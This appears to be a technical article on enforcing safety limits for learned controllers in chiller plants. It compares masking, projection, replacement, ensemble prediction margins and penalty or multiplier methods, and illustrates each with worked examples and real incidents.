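When a command mixes temperatures and flows, each value should be divided by the width of its range before the distance is measured. Otherwise, a change of 1°F counts the same as a change of 1 gpm, and the projection may alter a setpoint by several degrees to avoid a trivial change in flow. Choices such as which chiller to run may have no meaningful distance between them, and Krasowski and colleagues note that projection may then be impossible to define.

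### Rounding and the final check

Equipment often accepts commands only in fixed steps, and rounding to those steps can undo the correction. If the pumps accept only multiples of 250 gpm, the projected flows of 2,700 gpm are each rounded to 2,750, and their total of 5,500 exceeds the cap of 5,400.

Rounding both flows down to 2,500 gpm satisfies the cap but leaves 400 gpm unused, although 2,750 and 2,500 gpm would also be permitted. Rounding down could also break a minimum. Helm and colleagues' method uses information from the projection to decide which quantities to round up while keeping all the limits satisfied. In their experiments, always rounding down raised costs by up to 35.9% compared with this method. They also show that rounding down can rule out some permitted commands that use a limit in full.

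The program should therefore check the exact command it will send, after all rounding and unit conversion. BCOOLER changes each command by whole multiples of that command's step size, so a design like this can apply the limits to values that the equipment will accept as they are.

Numerical error is another reason to check last. Projection software stops when its answer is close enough, and that answer may be slightly outside the permitted set. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a projection layer for an electrical system that allowed a voltage violation of up to 0.0104 per unit, about 1% of the nominal voltage. A violation this small was acceptable in operation, but the layer would need a fallback to give a hard guarantee.

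### Replacement by a known safe command

Replacement leaves permitted commands unchanged and swaps any forbidden command for one that the designer has arranged in advance:

a′ = a, if φ(s, a) = 1

a′ = ψ(s), if φ(s, a) = 0

The function ψ supplies a permitted command for state s. It can draw one at random from the permitted set or take one from a separate failsafe controller. For a chiller plant, an obvious choice is to keep the present setpoints. A random command would make little sense on a real chiller, though it may be useful during training in a simulator.

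A failsafe controller needs to supply only one command, so its work does not grow with the number of possible commands. But that command must also pass the check. For example, holding the setpoint at 50°F is no longer permitted once the weather triggers a rule requiring 46°F or lower.

When BCOOLER has no candidates, it returns control to the rule-based controller. This is a kind of replacement, but the rule-based controller does not have to obey BCOOLER's list of limits, so BCOOLER's guarantee ends when that controller takes over.

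### A benchmark of masking, projection and replacement

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilizing a drone moving in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms, TD3, SAC, DQN, continuous PPO and discrete PPO, and trained each combination ten times from different random starting points.

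All three methods prevented every safety violation during and after training. Without protection, the same algorithms kept violating safety constraints even after their performance had levelled off. The protected algorithms learned about as fast or faster, and performed better early in training, probably because they had fewer commands to explore.

Replacement earned the highest reward on the drone task, averaged over the five algorithms, and intervened less often than projection. The version tested drew its replacements at random, but Krasowski and colleagues also rate a failsafe controller combined with a reward penalty among the best options, and it is simple to build. Masking did well on the pendulum, but its results on the drone were mixed. Projection was the hardest to implement, because small numerical errors sometimes left the software with no solution. It also placed commands at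 the edge of the permitted set, which often left few permitted commands at the next step.

Deducting reward whenever the protection intervened improved both projection and replacement. It produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, and the average reward was higher than that of the unprotected programs. The penalty taught the program to propose fewer forbidden commands, but safety came from the check, which would have blocked those commands anyway.

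The ranking may not apply to a chiller plant. The tasks had only one or two commands, and the target state was well inside the safe region, so a program that performed well also tended to be safe. In a chiller plant, saving energy often pushes the setpoint towards a limit. Suppose the setpoint is 44°F, the highest permitted is 45°F, and the program keeps proposing 46.3°F. Projection moves the setpoint to 45°F, whereas replacement holds it at 44°F indefinitely, so the plant misses the energy saving available at 45°F.

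### How projection affects learning

Projection makes different proposals indistinguishable to the learning program. If the upper limit is 45°F, proposals of 46.3°F and 50°F both become 45°F and earn the same reward. If the best setpoint is 44°F, a program that proposes 50°F earns no more by trying 49°F, so the reward doesn't indicate that it should go lower. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that projection concentrates commands at the edge of the permitted set, and favors methods that convert every network output into a permitted command, as Liao and colleagues' formula does.

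Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and ask where the projection should sit during training. Many learning algorithms use two networks: an actor, which proposes commands, and a critic, which estimates the return from those commands. The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the critic evaluates the original proposal and has to learn from experience what the projection does to it. If the projection is instead part of the policy, the critic evaluates only corrected commands, and the training calculation works backwards through the projection to determine how to adjust the actor.

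Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is part of the policy or part of the environment. For A2C, whose critic judges states instead of commands, every training update is identical too. The choice does matter for TD3, whose critic judges commands. When the projection is part of the policy, backpropagating through it loses any information about moving directly towards or away from the limit. When it is part of the environment, a perfect critic would have the same problem, but a real critic's errors can leave the actor a gradient to follow.

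They tested both arrangements on the pendulum, a drone, a navigation task with obstacles, and a simulated building with a battery and a heat pump. With TD3 and no further changes, treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. In the building task, the score combined electricity cost and deviations from the desired temperature, with higher scores being better. The average return was −16.1 when the projection was part of the environment and −26.5 when it was part of the policy.

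One remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is half the square of the correction, a proposal of 50°F loses 12.5 points and one of 46.3°F loses about 0.8, so training again pushes proposals towards the limit. Another remedy is to train a second critic that predicts these penalties. With such remedies, making the projection part of the policy matched or beat the alternative on all four tasks, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

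The building results also qualify Krasowski and colleagues' finding about penalties. With TD3 and the projection in the environment, the lightest penalty cut corrections from about 17 to 3 per episode but lowered the average return from −16.1 to −18.7. A heavier penalty eliminated the corrections and lowered the return to −23.1. Results varied widely between runs, and with A2C the penalty helped slightly. Still, a designer who adds a penalty should check that it does not keep the program unnecessarily far from a limit where the plant costs least to run.

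The best arrangement also depends on the training method. Helm and colleagues train their program by calculating directly, in a simulator, how each decision changes the cost. When they left the projection out of that calculation, training failed. This problem mostly doesn't arise for BCOOLER because it has no actor to train, and its networks only have to predict what a command will do.

Krasowski et al. and Markgraf et al. both assume the set of permitted commands is known. For the pendulum and the drone, they calculated it from equations of motion with bounded disturbances, so their limits on commands also kept the future state safe. An engineer who has only a list of command limits can enforce it with the same methods, but working out which commands keep a real plant safe is a separate problem.

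### What is guaranteed

Any of these methods, combined with a final check, guarantees that no command outside the specified set leaves the checker. This guarantee does not depend on how well the learned program has been trained, and would hold even for a network that produced random numbers. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a trial of learned heating control in houses, the same 17°C floor applied to the learned controller and to the conventional planning controller tested alongside it.

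The guarantee holds only if the checking code is correct. A common error is mishandling "not a number", the value a computer produces for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether this value is above, below or equal to any number gives false, so a check that rejects setpoints below 40 or above 52 will let it through. A check that accepts only setpoints that are at least 40 and at most 52 will block it. The checker is much smaller than the network, so engineers can test it separately with commands just inside and just outside every limit, including joint limits.

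Mismatched units can disable a limit on a command, just as they can a limit on a sensor reading. The wrong configuration can also disable it. BCOOLER keeps each site's commands and limits in a separate configuration file, which makes the software easier to reuse, but a correct checker with the wrong site's file will enforce the wrong limits. A second check at the plant can catch some of these mistakes, provided it does not read the same file.

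Finally, when a limit depends on changing conditions, the checker needs their current values. Suppose the setpoint must be 46°F or lower when the outdoor air is above 85°F. The program reads 84°F, spends a minute choosing a setpoint of 47°F, and sends it when the air has reached 86°F. Reading the temperature again just before sending would catch this. But if the air passes 85°F a minute after the program sends the command, the setpoint will stay at 47°F until the next step, up to four minutes later. The checker can guarantee that a command is permitted when it is sent, but a limit that changes between steps needs either more frequent checks or a margin large enough to cover the change.

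## What a guaranteed limit on commands does not protect

The plant may fail to carry out a permitted command correctly. A machine may stop, a sensor may give a local control loop a wrong reading, or the building management system may change the command. In each case, a sensor reading can go outside its limit even though every command the program sends is in range.

### Losing a chiller between two commands

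In a constructed example, a plant has two 400-ton chillers at full output and a cooling load of 800 tons. The supply water is at 43°F and must not exceed 45°F. The learned controller sends commands every five minutes. Just after it sends one set, a chiller trips.

The building still puts 800 tons of heat into the water, but the remaining chiller removes only 400. The other 400 tons, about 1,407 kilowatts, warm the water. If the loop holds 50 cubic metres (50,000 kilograms), and each kilogram needs 4.19 kilojoules to warm by 1°C, the rate is:

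1,407 ÷ (50,000 × 4.19) = 0.0067°C per second, or about 0.4°C per minute

The water warms by 2°F (1.11°C) to 45°F in about 2 minutes 45 seconds. It is at about 46.6°F by the time the next commands are due.

Those commands can't correct the problem quickly. The remaining chiller is already at full output, so a lower setpoint makes no difference. If the plant has a spare chiller, the program can start it, but the water keeps warming until the spare begins to cool. A rule-based controller would also be late if it followed a typical rule and waited until the water had been too warm for 5 or 15 minutes.

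The calculation leaves out the heat that the pipes and coils absorb. It also holds the load at 800 tons, although warmer water would take less heat from the building's air. Both simplifications make the calculated warming faster than the actual warming would be.

Treating the water as well mixed has the opposite effect. Suppose 1,600 gallons per minute (gpm) flow round the loop and return at 55°F. Two chillers cool that flow by 12°F, to 43°F, but one cools it by only 6°F. With one chiller running, the supply water rises to 49°F as soon as the colder water already in the pipe has passed the sensor. About eight minutes later, after going round the loop, that water leaves the plant at 55°F. The average rate of warming is the same as in the well-mixed calculation, but the first jump breaks the limit almost immediately.

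A loop of 50 cubic metres is also fairly large for this load, at about 16.5 gallons per ton. A chiller manual on ManualsOnline specifies at least 3 gallons per ton for ordinary comfort cooling, and 6 to 10 for uses such as process cooling. At 3 gallons per ton, well-mixed water would warm by 2°F in about 30 seconds.

### Equipment that cannot do what the command asks

People in an office might not notice slightly warm water for a few minutes, but in a data centre the water can become too warm for the chillers to restart. This happened to Microsoft in Australia in August 2023, after lightning caused a voltage drop that shut down chillers. Thirteen did not restart automatically, so staff went from one to the next to restart them by hand. DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages* quotes Microsoft's explanation that the water had become too hot for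 the last five to restart by the time staff reached them.

iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* adds a preliminary finding about the automatic restart. It failed because the pumps never received a run signal from the chillers. A command to start a chiller can therefore be within its permitted range and still have no effect, either because another machine has not responded or because the chiller's own protection blocks it.

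Equipment also loses capacity gradually. Luo and colleagues report that mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months to years, until someone cleans its heat exchangers. If each chiller in the constructed plant had lost 10% of its capacity, the two would remove 720 tons of heat, 80 tons less than the load. The water would take about 14 minutes to warm from 43 to 45°F, so the controller would have at least two more chances to act. Lowering the setpoints would not help, and the controller would have to start another chiller or reduce the load.

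### A local loop that follows the wrong reading

A local loop controls the reading from its own sensor. If the reading is wrong, the loop can push the plant far from the setpoint while appearing to work correctly.

In September 2018, this caused fires and explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, though no learned controller was involved. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), pressure regulators reduced the gas from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5 before it reached homes. At one station, the regulators measured the pressure in an old cast-iron main that a construction crew was replacing. When the crew disconnected that main, its pressure fell. The regulators opened to raise it, but the gas was now going into the new main, so the measured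 pressure did not rise and the regulators opened fully.

The accident killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. It happened without anyone sending a bad setpoint. The station's backup regulator was also measuring the pressure in the old main, so it opened too.

In a chiller plant, correcting a faulty sensor can also change the result of a command. If a technician had recalibrated the BCOOLER chiller sensor that read 2°F high, the same 47°F setpoint would have produced water at 47°F instead of 45°F, and the supply water would have violated its temperature limit. Luo and colleagues show a large jump of this kind in chiller readings after a recalibration.

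### Commands that change or persist after the program sends them

At the BCOOLER sites, the building management system could alter a recommendation, and the software that turned recommendations into equipment commands changed several times during the live experiments. The same recommendation could therefore have different effects in different weeks.

Changing only part of a recommendation can break a limit that depends on several commands together. Suppose each condenser-water pump may carry at most 1,800 gpm, and the program requests 3,500 gpm from two pumps, or 1,750 each. The management system blocks the second pump from starting because it stopped too recently, but still accepts the flow request. The first pump then speeds up toward 3,500 gpm, nearly twice its limit. To prevent this, the management system should check the whole set of commands again after altering any of them.

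A command can also remain in effect after the conditions that made it suitable have changed. Suppose the load is 300 tons at 7 a.m., and the program sends a command to run one 400-ton chiller. The program then loses its connection to the plant, and the management system keeps using the last command it received. At 2 p.m. the load reaches 800 tons, but only one chiller is running. The shortfall is the same as in the lost-chiller example, although no equipment has broken.

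The plant's own controls need to detect a lost connection and switch to the rule-based controller, because the program can't send a message handing control back over the same broken connection. A delayed command could also arrive late and overwrite a newer one. A time stamp and an expiry time on each command would let the plant reject late commands.

### Permitted commands that do harm together

Starting a second chiller can trip the first. In an example from a Trane manual on ManualsOnline, one pump sends 610 gpm through one chiller. Switching on an identical pump and chiller raises the total flow to 870 gpm, but each chiller receives only 435 gpm, so the first loses almost 30% of its flow at once.

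When the water flow through a chiller drops, the chiller briefly produces as much cooling as before, so it cools the smaller flow by more. If it had been cooling 610 gpm by 10°F, it would cool 435 gpm by about 14°F. Water that returned at 54°F would leave at 40°F instead of 44°F, and the refrigerant would become colder too. If the refrigerant becomes too cold, the chiller trips, so a command intended to add capacity can leave the plant with no more capacity than it had.

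The drop is larger when the next chiller's valve opens and the total flow stays the same. According to a Trane design manual on ManualsOnline, flow through each running chiller then falls by 50% if one is running and by 33% if two are. By comparison, Trane's *Low evaporator temperature RTAC*, a troubleshooting note for an air-cooled chiller, lists changes in flow or load of more than 10% per minute as something to check for when investigating such trips.

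The usual precaution is to reduce the first chiller's output before opening the second one's valve. ManualsOnline's *Chiller System Design and Control*, another extract from Trane's guidance, suggests limiting the running chillers to 50 to 60% of their demand, or raising the chilled-water setpoint one to three minutes before the valve opens. A controller that sends one set of commands every five minutes cannot time these steps itself, so either the plant's local logic must do so or the controller must be able to send a timed sequence.

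Engineers can write the required order as an action constraint, but range limits on the individual commands would not include it.

The timing of ordinary commands can matter as much as their order. In October 2023, a failure at a Singapore data centre disrupted online banking and cash machines at DBS and Citibank. Equinix, which ran the centre, said that a contractor had mistakenly sent an incorrect signal, which closed the valves for the chilled-water buffer tanks. *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, a commentary from Nanyang Technological University, reports that this affected the flow of chilled water to the cooling system. "Closed" is a normal position for a valve, so a range check would have allowed the command.

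### Ranges that suit only mild weather

At one BCOOLER site, the permitted number of running chillers was zero to three. If each has a capacity of 400 tons, running one is sensible at a load of 300 tons, but at 800 tons it provides only half the cooling the plant needs. BCOOLER's hand-written rule for the number of chillers avoided this problem.

A setpoint range can fail in the same way. Suppose the pumps can deliver at most 1,800 gpm and the building's coils can warm the water to no more than 60°F (constructed figures). The greatest amount of cooling the water can deliver, in tons, is:

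1,800 × (60 − supply temperature in °F) ÷ 24

With supply water at 52°F, the result is 600 tons. That is plenty for a 400-ton load in spring but too little for an 800-ton load in August, even if the chillers have spare capacity. An 800-ton load requires supply water no warmer than about 49°F.

An engineer could set 49°F as the maximum all year, but this would waste electricity in mild weather. Letting the maximum change with the load would avoid the waste, but the limit would then depend on an accurate load measurement. The choice matters most in hot weather, when equipment runs close to capacity. Luo and colleagues suggest that running close to capacity also left BCOOLER less room to save energy at high loads.

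### A large error that a hard limit would stop

A limit on commands can still prevent a serious accident. On 5 February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the dosing setpoint for sodium hydroxide (lye) rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back. The event did not involve a learned controller.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes the higher concentration as potentially lethal and reports plant officials' estimate that the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) adds that, according to the city manager, acidity alarms would have detected the change.

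The cause of the change is uncertain. *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) attributed it to an unknown person with remote access, and Idaho National Laboratory later analysed it as an attack. But *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the FBI could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started it. The advisory's summary still attributes the change to "unidentified cyber actors".

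In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called the reported cyberattack a "non-event". Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports his account that an employee had clicked the wrong buttons. Braithwaite also said the FBI had concluded there was no attack, which goes further than the bureau's own statement. ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* (2023) reports that the sheriff's investigation was still open at the time.

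A hard limit would work the same way whether the command came from an intruder, an employee or a learned program. With a hypothetical limit of 300 parts per million, the plant would reject a setpoint of 11,100. But the check would have to be in the plant's own control system, because a check inside a learned controller would not cover a change made on the operator's screen.

The limit would be less useful against a smaller mistake. Idaho National Laboratory explains that the Oldsmar system allowed a wide range of doses because the groundwater's composition varied. With a limit of 300, a setpoint of 250 would pass even on a day when the water needed 100, and the plant would have to rely on measurements of the treated water to detect the error.

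CISA recommends physical limits as well, such as a chemical pump too small to raise the water's pH to a dangerous level. That pump would still limit the dose if someone took control of the software.

### The case for narrow ranges

An experienced operator might object that these failures are rare, and that narrow ranges chosen from years of operation protect a plant well enough. Google narrowed the range of its data-centre controller for safety. Suppose a plant has kept its chiller setpoints between 42 and 46°F for ten years, and the supply water has stayed below its limit. Those years included hot days, drifting sensors and equipment trips, so the record covers many problems that an engineer might leave out of a model. The range is also easy to check and doesn't depend on a prediction.

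This argument holds when the plant responds slowly. If a storage tank increased the well-mixed water in the constructed plant to 500 cubic metres, the water would take about 28 minutes to warm by 2°F after the loss of a 400-ton chiller. The controller could act several times in that period, and an operator might have time to intervene. With 50 cubic metres, the water would exceed its temperature limit before the next command, however narrow the setpoint range is.

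Spare capacity has a similar benefit. If three 400-ton chillers share an 800-ton load and one trips, the other two can carry the load once they reach full output. But a program that saves energy may switch off the third chiller. In Luo and colleagues' data, two chillers used more electricity than one at a load of about 200 tons. The old controller's safety record may therefore depend on a spare chiller that the new controller no longer runs. Engineers can keep that protection by requiring enough running chillers to cover the loss of the largest one, though this uses more electricity.

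The new controller must also use the range much as the old one did. Suppose the rule-based controller used setpoints as high as 50°F only in cool weather and ran a single pump only at night. A learned controller could choose 50°F and one pump on a hot afternoon. Both values appear in the plant's history, but the plant has never run with both under those conditions.

Past experience is least useful when both the weather and the condition of the equipment differ from it. On 19 July 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed together at a Google data centre in London during extreme heat. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that engineers shut down servers about three and a half hours after the first alert, to prevent damage and a longer outage. The report does not mention a learned controller or an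 incorrect setpoint. If the remaining equipment cannot remove the heat, a setpoint in the usual range will not cool the building.

An engineer relying on a historical range should therefore check the load, the weather and the number of running machines when the data were recorded. Ten years of safe operation with three chillers running is weak evidence that the same setpoints will be safe with two.

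## Predicting whether a command will break a limit on sensor readings

For each candidate that meets the limits on commands, BCOOLER predicts what the constrained sensors will read over the next 15 minutes. It discards a candidate if any predicted reading comes too close to a limit, then chooses among the rest by predicted energy use. Luo and colleagues adapted this method from Google's data-centre controller, which had fewer commands to choose and steadier demand for cooling.

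### What the networks predict

Neural networks make the predictions from the 50 readings that describe the plant's current state and the 12 commands in the candidate. Each network has 25 outputs, one for energy use and one for each of the 24 observation constraints. For a limit on supply-water temperature, the output is the highest temperature the sensor is predicted to read in the next 15 minutes if the plant receives those commands.

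The training examples come from the plant's own records. For each past step, the program takes the state, the commands and the readings that followed. The training target is the highest of those readings if the constraint is an upper limit, or the lowest if it is a lower limit. For example, if three successive readings of the supply water temperature are 44.5, 45.2 and 44.6°F, the target is 45.2°F, which is above an upper limit of 45°F even though the average is below it. The target doesn't include brief peaks between readings, because the records don't contain them. The energy target is the plant's average power over the same period.

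Many reinforcement-learning programs use temporal-difference learning instead, in which the target includes the network's own estimate of later outcomes. The BCOOLER team avoided this partly because it is hard to apply to a maximum or minimum and can be unreliable when a program learns from old records. They also found that facility managers understood a fixed period more easily than a discount factor.

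A month of operation yields only about 10,000 examples. The team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far. They trained ten networks with the same design, each with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. For each candidate command, the program computes the mean of the ten predictions, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the networks disagree.

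### The filter and the choice

For an upper limit u, a candidate survives if:

μ + α × σ ≤ u

The term α × σ is the margin. BCOOLER used α = 1, so the mean prediction had to be at least one standard deviation below the limit. For a lower limit, such as a minimum flow, the equivalent test is μ − α × σ ≥ u. A candidate has to pass all 24 tests.

The program usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest pessimistic energy score, which is the candidate's predicted power plus α times the spread in the networks' predictions of that power. The table shows three hypothetical candidates and a supply-water limit of 45°F.

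| Candidate | Highest supply temperature | With margin | Power | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | 410 ± 5 kW | 415 kW |
| B | 44.7 ± 0.5°F | 45.2°F | 395 kW | Already discarded |
| C | 44.6 ± 0.2°F | 44.8°F | 400 ± 20 kW | 420 kW |

The filter removes B, even though its mean prediction is below the limit and it would use the least power. C has a lower predicted power than A, but the networks' predictions for C vary much more, so the program sends A.

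In the 5% of steps when the program explores, it subtracts the disagreement about power instead of adding it, which gives A a score of 405 kW and C a score of 380 kW. It then chooses at random among the remaining candidates, with probability proportional to e^(−0.01 × score). If the scores are in kilowatts, it picks C about 56% of the time and A about 44%. Trying C shows how much power the plant uses with those commands, which should reduce the disagreement later.

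The filter still removes B during exploration, so BCOOLER explores commands whose energy use is uncertain, but not those whose effect on the temperature is too uncertain. This is sensible on a working plant, but it may make BCOOLER slow to discover that a command like B is harmless.

The same α applies to both temperature and energy. In the example, C would beat A on energy if α were below about 0.67, and B would pass the filter if α were 0.6 or less. To get a larger temperature margin without making the program more cautious about energy, an engineer needs two separate settings.

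### Why the team did not use a policy network

Luo and colleagues say they would have had to carefully tune the weight of each objective and constraint in the reward to make a policy network, which outputs a command directly, satisfy all the limits.

Searching a list also keeps the limits separate from the networks. The networks predict a temperature, and the program compares it with the limit in the site's configuration file. If a manager lowers the limit from 45 to 44°F, the program can apply the new limit at the next step without retraining the networks. An engineer can also look up why the program rejected a particular command, which is much harder to work out from a policy network's output.

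### What the margin means

If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution and σ correctly measures their size, a command exactly at the margin with α = 1 would break the limit about 16% of the time. The table gives the corresponding figures for larger margins, with σ at 0.3°F and a limit of 45°F.

| α | Chance of breaking the limit at the margin | Warmest mean prediction allowed |
|---|---|---|
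| 1 | 16% | 44.7°F |
| 1.64 | 5% | 44.5°F |
| 3 | 0.13% | 44.1°F |

Commands further inside the margin are less likely to break the limit. Under the same assumptions, candidate A would break it about 0.4% of the time, C about 2%, and B about 27%.

A program that saves energy by running warmer water will often choose commands near the margin. If it chose a command exactly at the margin at each of the day's 288 five-minute steps, about 46 of the day's 15-minute predictions would end in a violation with α = 1, about 14 with α = 1.64, and about one every two and a half days with α = 3. There would be fewer separate incidents, because the 15-minute periods overlap and one warm reading can count in several of them.

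A larger margin may increase electricity use only slightly. Raising α from 1 to 3 in the table lowers the warmest permitted prediction by 0.6°F, or a third of a kelvin. At the 3% per kelvin found in the simulated plant described earlier, this would add about 1% to the chillers' electricity use. But with α = 3, all three candidates in the example would fail, since even A would come to 45.1°F. If no other candidate passed, BCOOLER would return control to the rule-based controller. A large α could therefore leave the learned controller switched off whenever its networks' predictions disagree.

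The right value of α also depends on the consequences of a violation. BCOOLER used the same α for every constraint, but an engineer could set a larger one for the limits that protect equipment.

### What the networks' disagreement leaves out

The 16% figure is probably too low for BCOOLER, because σ measures only how much the networks' predictions differ and leaves out random changes in the weather and the load. Suppose that in one recorded situation the supply water peaked at 44.4°F on half the days and 45.2°F on the others, depending on whether a lecture hall filled up. If the inputs don't include the lecture timetable, a network that minimises squared error will learn to predict the average, 44.8°F. All ten networks could predict almost exactly that figure, so the candidate would pass the filter but break the limit half the time.

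Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, the paper that BCOOLER's team cite for their ensemble, recommended having each network predict the spread of outcomes as well as the average. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) gives the usual way of combining the two kinds of uncertainty:

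σ²(total) = σ²(disagreement) + σ²(random variation)

If the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3°F and random variation has one of 0.4°F, the total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5°F. A margin of 0.3°F is then 0.6 standard deviations, and a command whose predicted reading is exactly that far inside the limit would break it about 27% of the time.

BCOOLER's networks minimised squared error and did not predict a spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested five networks of this kind on predicting songs' release years. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the true years contained only 20%. Release years are probably much harder to predict than water temperatures 15 minutes ahead, so the shortfall at a chiller plant could be far smaller.

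Disagreement among networks can understate their error even when the outcome they predict isn't random. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained five networks to predict the airflow forces on the surfaces of cars, using simulations that always gave the same result for the same car. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained about 68%. The networks shared some errors, which their disagreement did not measure. The researchers had to multiply σ by 2.6 to 3.4 to correct the intervals. If σ for a chiller plant had to be multiplied by 3, a command at BCOOLER's margin would break the limit about 37% of the time.

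The size of σ also depends partly on how engineers train the networks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a linear model with enough adjustable weights to fit its training data exactly. In that model, doubling the scale of the random starting weights doubles the disagreement, even though the data are the same. Practical networks only partly resemble this case, but the old α may not give the same protection after an engineer changes the training settings.

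An ensemble of ten networks also gives only a rough estimate of the spread of predictions. Tangsali and colleagues approximate the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n networks as 1/√(2(n − 1)). For ten networks this is about 24%, so if the reported σ is 0.3°F, the true value could easily be 0.23 or 0.37°F.

It is therefore safer to treat α = 1 as a tuning choice than as a known probability. An engineer can check the margin by recording the prediction for each command the program sends and counting how often the reading exceeds μ + σ. If this happens 30% of the time instead of the expected 16%, the margin is too small. Luo and colleagues do not report such a count.

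### What other methods promise

Designers can account for sensor limits in several other ways, which differ mainly in what the designer must specify and what the controller guarantees.

| Method | What the designer specifies | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and filter (BCOOLER) | A limit and a margin | Readings stay within the limit over the horizon if prediction errors are smaller than the margin |
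| Penalty in the reward | A price for violations | No particular level of safety |
| Multiplier | A budget for average violations | The average stays within the budget if training succeeds |
| Learned linear safety layer | A limit, usually with some slack | The next reading stays within the limit if the linear model is right |
| Predictive control with a learned linear model | Targets for the readings and the weight of each | Readings stay near their targets if the model is good enough |

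### A penalty in the reward

The simplest method deducts reward when a reading breaks its limit. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* ranks the constraints and gives the controller a large penalty for the highest-ranking one it has broken. Lower-ranking constraints don't count until the controller has corrected that one.

The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty, and sometimes no size produces the desired result. Suppose a plant can keep its supply water at 43°F using 420 kW, at 45°F using 410 kW, or at 47°F using 390 kW (invented figures). With a limit of 45°F, the middle option uses the least power allowed. If the designer adds a penalty of c kilowatts for each degree above 43°F, the three options score 420, 410 + 2c and 390 + 4c, where lower is better. The middle option beats the coldest only if c is below 5 and the warmest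 only if c is above 10, so no value of c gives it the best score.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) use a similar example to prove that this can happen, and argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They criticize penalties on the constrained quantity itself, but exempt penalties that apply only to the amount by which a limit is broken. In the chiller example, the exempted kind works if the penalty is more than 10 kW for each degree above 45°F, because the middle option then has the lowest total of power and penalty. But at 5 kW per degree, the total for the 47°F option is 400 kW, so the program would choose it and exceed the limit by 2°F.

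Finding a suitable penalty can take many attempts. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduced, designers who wanted to remove at least half of a neural network's connections needed seven complete training runs to find a suitable penalty. BCOOLER's team had no accurate simulator, so each attempt would have taken time on a working plant.

Penalties also make it harder to check whether someone has relaxed a limit. An operator can see and question a limit being raised from 45 to 46°F, but lowering a penalty from 12 to 8 looks like routine tuning, even though it may affect the water temperature more.

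Correcting a controller's commands before they are used may work better than training it with penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its commands corrected. It had far fewer temperature violations than a controller trained with penalties, and still saved substantial power.

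### A limit on average cost

Instead of fixing a price, the designer can set a budget and let the program adjust the price during training. The "cost" in this method measures violations, not money. For a chiller plant, it could be the number of minutes per day that the supply water is above 45°F. If J is the average cost and d is the budget, the program updates the price, called a multiplier and written λ, as follows:

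new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J − d))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. With a budget of 25 minutes, an average of 40 minutes and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. If the average later falls to 10 minutes, λ falls by 0.15, but never below zero. Ramirez and colleagues found η much easier to tune than a fixed penalty. In one classification task, the method met its target over a wide range of step sizes, while none of the fixed penalties they tried met it.

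The budget is in units that an operator can understand, but it applies to an average. If the water stays within its limit on 90 days out of 100 and exceeds it for 100 minutes on each of the other ten, the average is 10 minutes a day, well within a budget of 25 minutes. The building still lacks adequate cooling for those 100 minutes on each of the ten days.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use the same numbers to introduce a study of simulated robots. They ran each trained program for 100 episodes and compared its average cost with the average of its ten worst episodes. The budget for average cost was 25. On one navigation task, two programs that used a multiplier averaged 47 and 48, exceeding the limit their method was designed to meet. Their ten worst episodes averaged 110 and 116. CPO, another method that limits average cost, met the budget with an average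 of 19, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139 and it earned very little reward.

On the navigation tasks with many hazards, stricter constraints reduced the reward almost to zero before the worst episodes came within the budget. But on two simulated walking tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst episodes and kept a high reward. One of them was just a multiplier with a lower budget during training. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when safe behaviour is common and also earns a high reward.

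A chiller plant may be more like the walking tasks, because running the water 1°F colder adds less than 2% to the chillers' electricity use. This is only a guess based on the energy figures, and it could be wrong during a heatwave or when a chiller is lost. An average is also unsuitable for a limit that protects equipment, because a chiller can trip the first time its flow is too low.

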